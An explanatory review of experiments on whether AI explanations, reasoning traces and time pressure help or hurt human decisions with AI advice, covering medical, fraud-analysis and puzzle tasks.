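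People caught more errors with the two-sided explanation, accepting 46.9% of wrong answers compared with 54.2% when they saw only the answer. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, which is less likely to be chance, but both results need repeating with more people.

The better display depends on how often the AI is right. Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either traces or two-sided explanations. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had still accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, they would have judged about 69% correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations. Accepting every answer would have given them 80%. A two-sided explanation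 is therefore most attractive when the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful.

People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. In 83% of cases, they rated one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a separate model had written those explanations afterwards. They rated the answering model's own traces as helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer almost 87% of the time, but only about 56% of their judgements were correct.

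Reasoning traces did worse in a larger experiment. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic questions in the style of a US law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered five of them correctly. Participants who saw only the AI's answers solved an average of 6.18 questions, compared with 6.11 for those who saw a summary of its reasoning and 5.46 for those who saw a full trace.

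The summaries made people trust the AI more without improving their results. Full traces came with a lower score, but the traces themselves may not have caused the whole difference, because they came from a different model and participants had to press a button to see its final answer. The totals also combine questions the AI got right with questions it got wrong, so they do not show whether full traces led people to accept more errors or to reject more good advice.

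These participants could often work out the answer themselves. All three groups scored higher than the AI, and the group that saw only its answers outscored it by the most. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, chose problems that most participants could not solve. A long trace may therefore help readers who have no other way to judge an answer, but distract those who could have reasoned better alone.

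### What reviews of the evidence found

Reviews also offer little evidence that explanations reliably improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often improve decisions no more than an AI's prediction alone does. The meta-analysis covers older methods, so it doesn't show how well reasoning traces or other language-model explanations work.

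In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues found ten studies published by March 2023 that measured practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on the form of the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two participants.

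Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 medical practitioners who prescribed chemotherapy with AI advice. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. Some practitioners skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because it took so much effort to understand.

The review also includes a more favourable result from Gaube and colleagues, who asked 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists to read X-rays. Some images had marks showing what the advice was based on. The marks made diagnoses more accurate among the internal and emergency doctors, who had no specialist training in radiology, but did not significantly help the radiologists. Marks can apparently help a doctor who knows what an abnormality looks like but might not find it unaided, which is a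 realistic and useful kind of help in an emergency department.

### What separates helpful explanations from harmful ones

A language model's argument often gives no clear sign that its answer is wrong, unlike a wrong route through a maze, which visibly crossed a wall. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources, or inconsistencies in the explanation, might provide such a sign in an experiment with 308 people. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when either feature was present.

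Sources and inconsistencies both give readers something to compare. Readers can check a claim against its source, and two statements that contradict each other cannot both be true. Sources are the more practical remedy because designers can add them to every answer, while inconsistencies help only when the model happens to produce them. A model that writes better may contradict itself less often without being right more often, so developers who polish explanations until they always read smoothly may remove one of the few warnings that readers can use.

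Designers can also word explanations to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* adjusted explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Users then estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations worked partly as confidence scores in words, so it is unclear whether users needed the rest of the content.

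The accuracy of an explanation also matters, separately from the accuracy of the advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with no explanation and others with one of three types. Written explanations led to overreliance, but explanations of any type improved performance when right advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with an incorrect one. A doctor who reads that the left lung is cloudy but sees that it is clear has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

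The same experiment found that correct explanations of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it, and that inaccurate explanations of right advice also lowered performance. If the AI wrongly recommends admitting the patient with suspected pneumonia, an accurate list of his readings could make the mistake more convincing. Designers who measure only whether each statement in an explanation is true would miss this problem.

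Sometimes an explanation exposes a fault and people still do not act on it. The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which clinicians performed worse when they used biased AI models. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but seeing this did not help the clinicians recover their performance. Sarah Jabbour, one of the researchers, said that developers still needed better ways to communicate a model's reasons to clinicians. A doctor who has never learned how such models fail may miss the significance of an explanation that would alarm an engineer. Teaching clinicians which mistakes to expect, as in the vehicle experiments, might help, but the training would have to cover much more varied faults.

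The effect of an explanation also depends on what readers can do without it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve each problem. Those who said they knew the answer correctly judged 80% of the AI's answers without an explanation, and did no better with any of the four kinds of explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem correctly judged 46.7% without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. These groups are small, but the pattern resembles the results for skin disease, where physicians did best with the prediction alone, and for X-rays, where the marks helped only the doctors who were not radiologists.

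Designers could offer explanations mainly to people who need them, but the least knowledgeable readers are also the least able to spot a false explanation. The best candidates may be users who can recognise a right answer when someone points to it but would struggle to find it alone. An emergency doctor looking at an X-ray on which the AI has marked a shadow fits this description better than a patient reading a written explanation of a rash, or a radiologist who would have seen the shadow anyway.

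The timing of explanations may also matter. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin disease study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion, and suggests asking users for their own diagnosis first. That is unlikely to be enough by itself, because every student in the prescribing experiment answered first, and explanations of wrong advice still led many of them to switch from the right drug.

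## What a deadline does to the use of advice and explanations

None of those experiments compared hurried readers with unhurried ones. A deadline leaves people less time to check an AI's advice, so they may accept more of it, including more that is wrong. But a deadline also makes people worse at the task, so following the AI becomes a better choice. Researchers who have varied the time available have found both effects. Which effect matters more depends largely on how accurate the AI is.

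### Puzzles against the clock

In one of the most detailed tests, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, one alien needed tranquillisers if it had migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and under another rule brain fog meant low blood pressure. Participants had to chain the rules together and choose one medicine. When two medicines were correct, the one that treated more of the symptoms earned a full mark and the other earned half.

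The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, which gave it an accuracy of 70%. Each recommendation came with a short explanation that named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to the medicine. One group saw the advice and explanation along with the puzzle. Another answered first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change the answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements.

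Some participants also saw two clocks. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. Nobody had to stop at zero, so the pressure came from watching the time run out.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. The table gives each result without clocks, then with them. Overreliance here includes accepting second-best medicines as well as wrong ones.

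| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

Hurrying lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only three when they had advice in either order. The three-point fall could be due to chance. The 18-point rise in overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle was statistically significant.

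Overreliance could rise by 18 points while accuracy barely fell because the AI's advice was less than ideal on only 40% of puzzles. The rise therefore means people accepted about seven more poor recommendations in every 100 puzzles. Some of those lost people only half a mark, and at that speed they would have got some of the puzzles wrong anyway. They may also have accepted more good advice, but Swaroop and colleagues did not report underreliance separately.

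The clocks also changed which arrangement looked better. It made little difference without them whether the advice came before or after a first answer, but under time pressure, people who saw the advice at once were 14 seconds faster per puzzle. At those average speeds, a participant who saw the advice at once would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, earning 21.7 marks and losing 7.6. A participant who had to answer first would treat about 22, earning 16.6 marks and losing 5.2.

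With immediate advice, people therefore earn about five more marks and lose about 2.4 more. Immediate advice is better unless losing a mark does more than about twice as much harm as earning one does good. A doctor with a full waiting room might accept that trade for sprained ankles but not for chest pain. The calculation also assumes that more patients are always waiting, because working faster gains little once the queue has cleared.

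No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations prevented errors, caused them or went unread. Participants could easily check an explanation by confirming that the alien had the intermediate symptom and that the rules connected it to the medicine. But a second-best medicine would pass this check too, because it was also correct under the rules. Participants had to work through the other rules to discover that a better medicine existed, so someone in a hurry could check the explanation properly and still accept the second-best one.

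### Habits that outlast the rush

Before that experiment, Swaroop and colleagues ran one in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the weak result is that the pressure had a lasting effect. After people who began without clocks had worked through a block with them, they kept much the same hurried pace when the clocks disappeared again. The researchers suggest that these people had learned a quick way to do the puzzles and stuck to it, even if it made them less accurate.

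An emergency doctor who learns to use an AI on busy nights might likewise skim its explanations on quiet ones. If so, hospitals could be wrong to expect staff to read explanations carefully whenever they have time. The experiment lasted less than an hour, though, so it cannot show whether such habits last until the next day.

In the larger experiment, people who accepted more poor advice than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the next ten. Personality questionnaires, including questions about how much people enjoy thinking, did not significantly predict who these people were. A system that adapts to its users would therefore do better to track how they respond to advice than to rely on such questionnaires.

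The half of participants who overrelied less achieved complementarity, doing better than both the AI and people working alone, even under time pressure. The other half did no better than the AI when they were hurried. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, because people who accept fewer of the AI's mistakes get more answers right. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the second ten.

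Hurried people in the mixture group sometimes saw the advice at once and sometimes had to answer before seeing it. On hard puzzles, those prone to overreliance scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they answered first. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster with immediate advice. This suggests that an AI could slow down only the users who need it, and only on difficult cases.

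That analysis was exploratory, and the group prone to overreliance probably contained only about two dozen people. Their scores suggest that they rejected some good advice as well as accepting bad advice. The AI was as accurate on hard puzzles as on easy ones, so anyone who copied all of its advice would have scored about 70%. This group scored 55% with the advice in front of them, though they may have happened to see unusually bad recommendations. When they answered before seeing the advice, they scored about as well as they would have by copying the AI, but took considerably longer.

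An AI that shows its advice only on some cases could also increase overreliance. When there was no time pressure, people in the mixture group overrelied on immediate advice more than people who received it on every puzzle, perhaps because it was scarcer. Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference under time pressure, when people already accepted so much poor advice that scarcity did not seem to increase their overreliance.

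### Whether a fuller display makes up for lost time

If reasons save people work, they should be especially valuable when time is short. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission in the vehicle task, in which people accept or reject an aid's choice of vehicle. In the earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with a full display took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide correctly, so 12 seconds is tight even for people the display helps.

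The shorter limit made participants less accurate and increased their workload. The fuller display improved accuracy overall and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. Their finding is consistent with the display helping equally at both speeds or helping less at 12 seconds, but not with transparency compensating for lost time.

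In a later paper, Tatasciore and colleagues report that the benefit of the fuller display in the time-pressure experiment came more from people accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. The display also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. It therefore helped in much the same way as in the pooled analysis, where most missions allowed more time.

This result is discouraging for explanations of opaque models. The display let people spot a mistake by comparing a bar with a map, yet it did not offset the loss of 13 seconds. A paragraph of text takes longer to read and has no map to compare it with, so it is unlikely to offset that loss either.

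### Rationales and highlighted words under a timer

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith included the group missing from the alien puzzles. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights of the words that had influenced it or a short rationale from ChatGPT. Everyone answered once before seeing the verdict and again afterwards.

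Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The basic scheme paid a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. A second also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The third paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

Under the basic scheme, the rationales improved both kinds of reliance. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one more often when the AI was right, and people whose first answer was right kept it more often when the AI was wrong. Under the timer, both benefits disappeared. People with rationales followed good advice no more often than people with highlighted words, who generally followed it less often than people with no explanation. Rationales were the format that helped most under the basic scheme and the one the deadline hurt most, but they still produced slightly higher accuracy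 across the whole experiment.

Haduong and Smith suggest that the timer made people rely more on the AI. One participant admitted giving up on the timed reviews and going along with the AI's verdict. But heavier reliance cannot fully explain the result, because people who simply followed more of the AI's advice would also have corrected more of their own mistakes when it was right. Participants given rationales instead followed less good advice and more bad advice, so the timer seems to have impaired their judgement.

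Participants also hurried more than they had to. They averaged about 20 seconds on timed reviews, leaving a third of the permitted time unused, and about 30 seconds on the others. A visible countdown may therefore do harm beyond the effect of the time limit itself. A hospital that displays waiting times beside an AI's advice could have the same problem.

The threat of losing money instead made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. This is not surprising, because unaided people get only about 55% of these reviews right, little better than guessing. As with the Nairobi students who were offered a month's income, people need a way to find the right answer before more time can help them.

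The results for particular explanations are uncertain because each person saw only four right and four wrong verdicts under each payment scheme. In a statistical model of the full data, pressure had no clear effect on whether people took good advice, but it weakened their resistance to bad advice and slightly lowered their accuracy. Explanations were also associated with weaker resistance to bad advice overall, even though rationales helped under the basic scheme.

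### Which part of the decision is rushed

A doctor may have too little time to examine a patient or too little time to consider the AI's advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied these two kinds of time pressure separately. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, giving their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to consider it, and tended to keep their own answer when they had to decide quickly.

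In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, more time made people follow the AI more. *Deciding Fast and Slow*, by Rastogi and colleagues, found an apparently opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues report that in that experiment, more time reduced anchoring on the AI's recommendation and let people rely more on their own knowledge.

The results are compatible if people anchor on whichever answer comes first, whether the AI's or their own, and need time to move away from it. A deadline would then keep them close to that first answer. This would also explain why time pressure increased overreliance more among people who saw the AI's advice at once than among people who had already chosen a medicine. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, but it gives designers a reason to consider the order in which they present information to users in a hurry.

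The order of advice and inspection also mattered in airport-style luggage screening. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When an aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time harmed performance with or without the aid, but when the advice came afterwards, it harmed only people working without the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if people inspect the image first.

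The alien puzzles do not support such a firm rule, because accuracy there fell by three points with either order. This may be because the luggage experiments fixed the inspection time, while people solving the puzzles chose how long to spend, and those who saw the advice at once used it to go faster. People screening luggage could not save time by skipping the inspection, so looking first may have had very little disadvantage for them. A doctor usually controls her own pace, so her position is closer to that of the people treating aliens in the puzzles.

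### Hurried users with a reliable aid

Accepting more advice under time pressure can improve decisions if the AI is much better at the task than the user. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants judged whether it showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right in 92.3% of cases. They had unlimited time to make their final decision but could not see the faces again.

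When people had two seconds to look, their first answers were right about 63% of the time, compared with about 68% when they had ten seconds. Seeing the system's verdict raised these figures to 77.6% and 79.8%, which narrowed the gap by more than half. People also changed their first answers more often after the shorter viewing, which was reasonable because more of those answers were wrong.

Greater reliance did not lead to significantly more acceptance of the system's errors, but this is weak reassurance because each person saw only two errors at each viewing time. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the share of correct answers by 44% after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten seconds. A larger experiment might well confirm that difference.

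Participants were much more likely to switch when they doubted their first answer. Those who said it was a guess changed it to match the system in 30% of cases where the system was right and 33% of cases where it was wrong. Those who said they were definitely right changed it in 6.7% of cases, whether the system was right or wrong. With the faces gone, participants couldn't check a particular verdict and had little except their own confidence to go on. That confidence was a poor guide, because even first answers that people called definite were right only 74% of the time.

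The participants would have done much better by accepting every verdict from the system, which was wrong in less than 8% of cases. About 21% of their final answers were wrong, so in at least 13 cases out of 100 they must have answered incorrectly when the system was right. With an aid this accurate, underreliance reduced accuracy more than the time limit did.

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found a similar pattern in a simulated medical search. Participants looked for target letters in an image and moved the mouse over it as they searched, so the researchers could see how much of it they examined. Time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, so they evidently followed its advice without checking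 it thoroughly. Even so, they still overruled some good advice and always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance if the aid was highly reliable and worsened it if the aid was not.

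*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* adds that task difficulty matters. It describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a reliable aid and did worse than it, while hurried people followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid. The paper's own, newer experiment suggests that pressure brings this benefit only when targets are hard to find, because people who can easily see the target themselves have little to gain from deferring to a machine.

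People may not notice that a deadline has changed their behaviour. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, reports about the same small rise in reliance under time pressure as *Stuck on Suggestions*. Participants' confidence in their estimates barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. A pathologist who checks the AI's advice only when she feels unsure might therefore check no more often under a deadline, even though she is relying on it more.

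### When faster acceptance is sensible

A deadline lowers the user's accuracy but not the AI's. In the alien puzzles, people working alone were four points less accurate than the AI without a time limit and 19 points less accurate with one. It was therefore reasonable for them to rely on the AI more under time pressure, and some extra overreliance came with that. But hurried people with advice still scored four to six points above the AI, so they would have done worse by simply following it.

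Whether the price is worth paying depends on how much more right and wrong advice people accept. For a yes-or-no decision, leaving aside the time saved, accepting more advice does more good than harm if:

**p × g > (1 − p) × b × L**

Here p is the AI's accuracy, g is the increase in the share of correct advice the user accepts, and b is the increase in the share of wrong advice the user accepts. L is the harm from accepting wrong advice divided by the harm from rejecting correct advice.

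Under a deadline, people who saw the AI's advice along with the alien puzzles accepted 18 percentage points more wrong advice. Suppose a deadline does the same to a doctor, and also makes the doctor accept six points more right advice, a figure invented for this example. The table shows the net benefit per 100 cases, counting each avoided rejection of right advice as one unit.

| AI's accuracy | Both errors equally harmful | Accepting wrong advice twice as harmful |
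|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.6 | −10.8 |
| 80% | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| 95% | +4.8 | +3.9 |

The break-even accuracy is 75% if accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting correct advice, and about 86% if it does twice as much. The AI's accuracy in the experiments falls on both sides of these figures. The face-matching system was right in 92.3% of cases, so people had much to gain by accepting its answers more readily. Haduong and Smith chose hotel reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, so accepting all its advice was no better than tossing a coin.

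How much doctors should rely on an AI during a rush depends on its accuracy on the cases that arrive then. A new disease, which Ghassemi warned could mislead a model, could also crowd an emergency department. Doctors would then have less time to check the AI's advice just when it was more often wrong. The queue might lead them to rely on it more, especially if they judged it by its usual accuracy.

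A hurried doctor can reasonably skip most explanations from an AI that is right in 95% of cases. If the AI is right in only 60%, she needs to check far more often, but a deadline may leave her too little time to use an explanation that would have helped on a quiet shift. With hotel reviews, a deadline kept people from using written rationales that would have helped them if they had had more time.

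A doctor should spend more time checking some of an AI's advice than the rest. If sending home a patient with pneumonia does twice as much harm as an unnecessary admission, the figures above give a break-even accuracy of about 86% for advice to discharge but only 60% for advice to admit. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both kinds of advice, she could accept its advice to admit more quickly, but she should protect the time she needs to check its advice to discharge.

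## Who reads explanations in real work, and what they cost

A doctor can set aside time to check risky advice only if she is still using the AI. Participants in timed experiments have the advice in front of them and little else to do, but people at work can skip an explanation or stop opening the tool that provides it.

### When staff stop opening the tool

SHAKED, a decision aid built on several large language models, ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the evaluation published in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the aid. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

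Even so, doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each further hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened the aid for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took about nine minutes less in the unit with the aid, but that difference could be due to chance.

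Yesil attributes the decline in use to tired doctors and an interface that added to their work. That is plausible, but the hourly decline restarts with each shift, so it cannot by itself explain why use also fell over the four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that they rarely learned anything new from the aid. Their reluctance varied by task, since the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

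These figures measure use of the whole tool, so they only set an upper limit on how many doctors could have read its explanations. The same limitation applies to uptake records from other deployed systems, such as those in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), which come from eight months of consultations at Kenyan clinics that had a language-model aid.

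SHAKED also shows that users under pressure may leave the tool unopened, an option that most timed experiments rule out. A doctor who never opens it cannot be misled by it, but she also misses its good advice.

### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare explanation formats, but found that people often barely looked at the explanations. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation before giving a final answer. That figure may include the quarter of participants who saw advice without an explanation.

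The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. This was a harsh test because the instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

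Skimming did not obviously hurt participants' accuracy. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this does not show that reading made people less accurate, but many participants evidently had little need to read.

The format of the explanation greatly affected how long people took, although every format conveyed the same kind of information about which facts had influenced the AI. Compared with advice alone, people took 1.9 times as long when the facts were highlighted in the student's record, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. The written explanation was also the most persuasive. Among participants with no experience of AI who had disagreed with its advice, those given written explanations switched to the AI's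 answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell right advice from wrong.

Doctors might look at explanations more carefully than online volunteers, who have little at stake. In Festor, Nagendran and colleagues' *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), 38 doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and chose doses of two treatments, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise the prescription. The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves and made two of them dangerous. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations: ranked factors, influential training cases, the predicted effect on mortality, and a comparison with other doses.

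The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they would ask for senior help, but also 29% of the safe ones. They were under no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme, so these rates may be worse on a crowded ward.

Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation. Their eyes settled on the explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

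Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could presumably see at once that an extreme dose was wrong. Explanations might have been more useful for the safe advice they rejected, but every doctor saw explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment what difference the explanations made.

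The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful a doctor rated each type of explanation and how much they looked at it.

Explanations drew more useful attention when they told readers where to look in the original evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, but gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

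Having the card available led participants to check wrong advice against the X-ray more. They looked back and forth between the two 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 times for participants without the card, and spent 5.12 seconds looking at the X-ray instead of 4.26. But they still rejected only 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without the card, and Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

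### When clinicians ask for reasons

Interviews suggest that clinicians would like to choose when to read explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Six said that the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or decision was. One nurse said that a suggestion about which bed to use needed little explanation, unlike a difficult diagnosis of pneumonia. Half the participants wanted short, simple, optional explanations.

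Two participants said junior staff needed reasons more than senior staff, who could rely on experience. Two comments are weak evidence for this common assumption, although it makes sense that someone still learning would want to know which readings mattered. Junior doctors may get better help from colleagues, who can answer questions that an explanation panel cannot. In the sepsis simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

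Rahman and colleagues also showed participants different lists of reasons for the same alert. Most were not worried about the differences as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. An imperfect explanation does less harm when the alert prompts an examination than when it recommends a drug. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews could not show whether the clinicians would recognise a false alarm from the reasons listed.

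Staff in an HIV clinic wanted explanations mainly to help them decide what to do next. In Wu, Vera and colleagues' *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 16 staff in South Carolina tried a prototype that estimated the risk that a patient's treatment would stop suppressing the virus. One clinician wanted a percentage for each cause, to be able to ask a social worker to find housing for a patient whose risk came partly from homelessness. Another had little interest in each factor's weight.

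The request for percentages is reasonable but risky. The prototype used LIME, so the percentages would describe the model's prediction, not how much the patient's risk would fall if he were housed. In the data, homelessness may partly be a proxy for other problems, such as missed appointments, that housing alone would not solve.

The clinician who did not care about weights would open an explanation only when the AI's estimate conflicted with their own. This fits the behaviour that Spillner and colleagues recorded, and it could save a lot of time. Suppose that in yes-or-no decisions the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, a doctor is wrong in 30%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, so the doctor can skip the other 62 explanations. However, both will be wrong in six of those 62 cases, with no disagreement to prompt the doctor to check.

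If the doctor and the AI both trust the same faulty oxygen reading, they will share more errors. The doctor also needs to form her own opinion before she can notice a disagreement, and she may not do so if she is hurried and sees the AI's advice first. Reading explanations only when the AI disagrees is a sensible way to save time, but it won't help her catch mistakes they both make.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) suggest that designers offer a short reason, with more detail on request. They interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype warning system for heart failure. Most preferred a SHAP chart. They found a simple rule too superficial and a counterfactual useful for thinking about what to do. The interviews recorded preferences about one patient's case and did not measure whether decisions improved. In the vehicle experiments,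 people were no more accurate when they could open a fuller display on request.

### Fraud analysts and content moderators

To measure what explanations add at work, researchers need to test professionals doing their usual task with and without explanations. Many comparisons omit one of these elements. For example, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen during surgery more successfully with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but nobody tested how they did with the predictions alone.

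Two studies of online fraud made the right comparison. A model automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, leaving analysts to judge those in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts the purchase details alone, then added the model's risk score, and finally the six factors that most influenced the score. The researchers identified these factors with LIME, SHAP and a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

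| Information shown | 2021 accuracy | 2021 time | 2022 accuracy | 2022 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Details and risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |

In the earlier study, analysts were less accurate with explanations than with the purchase details alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations also appeared to recover some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the risk score, but that difference was not significant either. The study does show that analysts worked faster with explanations than with the details alone.

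Jesus and colleagues chose purchases so that half were fraudulent. In practice, only about 15% of the purchases that reached analysts were, so the analysts may have expected far less fraud than they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real rate and let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also used 500 purchases for each type of display, compared with 200 or 300 before.

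With these changes, analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than with the details alone. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly improving accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud. The researchers therefore also estimated the revenue lost to mistakes, which was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% with the three explanations. These differences were not significant either.

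The decision times appear to include ten minutes for each purchase passed to a senior colleague. Without that addition, the analysts' own time comes to about 38 seconds per purchase with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with explanations. Explanations therefore added about 4 to 11 seconds, compared with 2 or 3 seconds per image in the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues. An extra ten seconds on each of 500 purchases would add 83 minutes of work.

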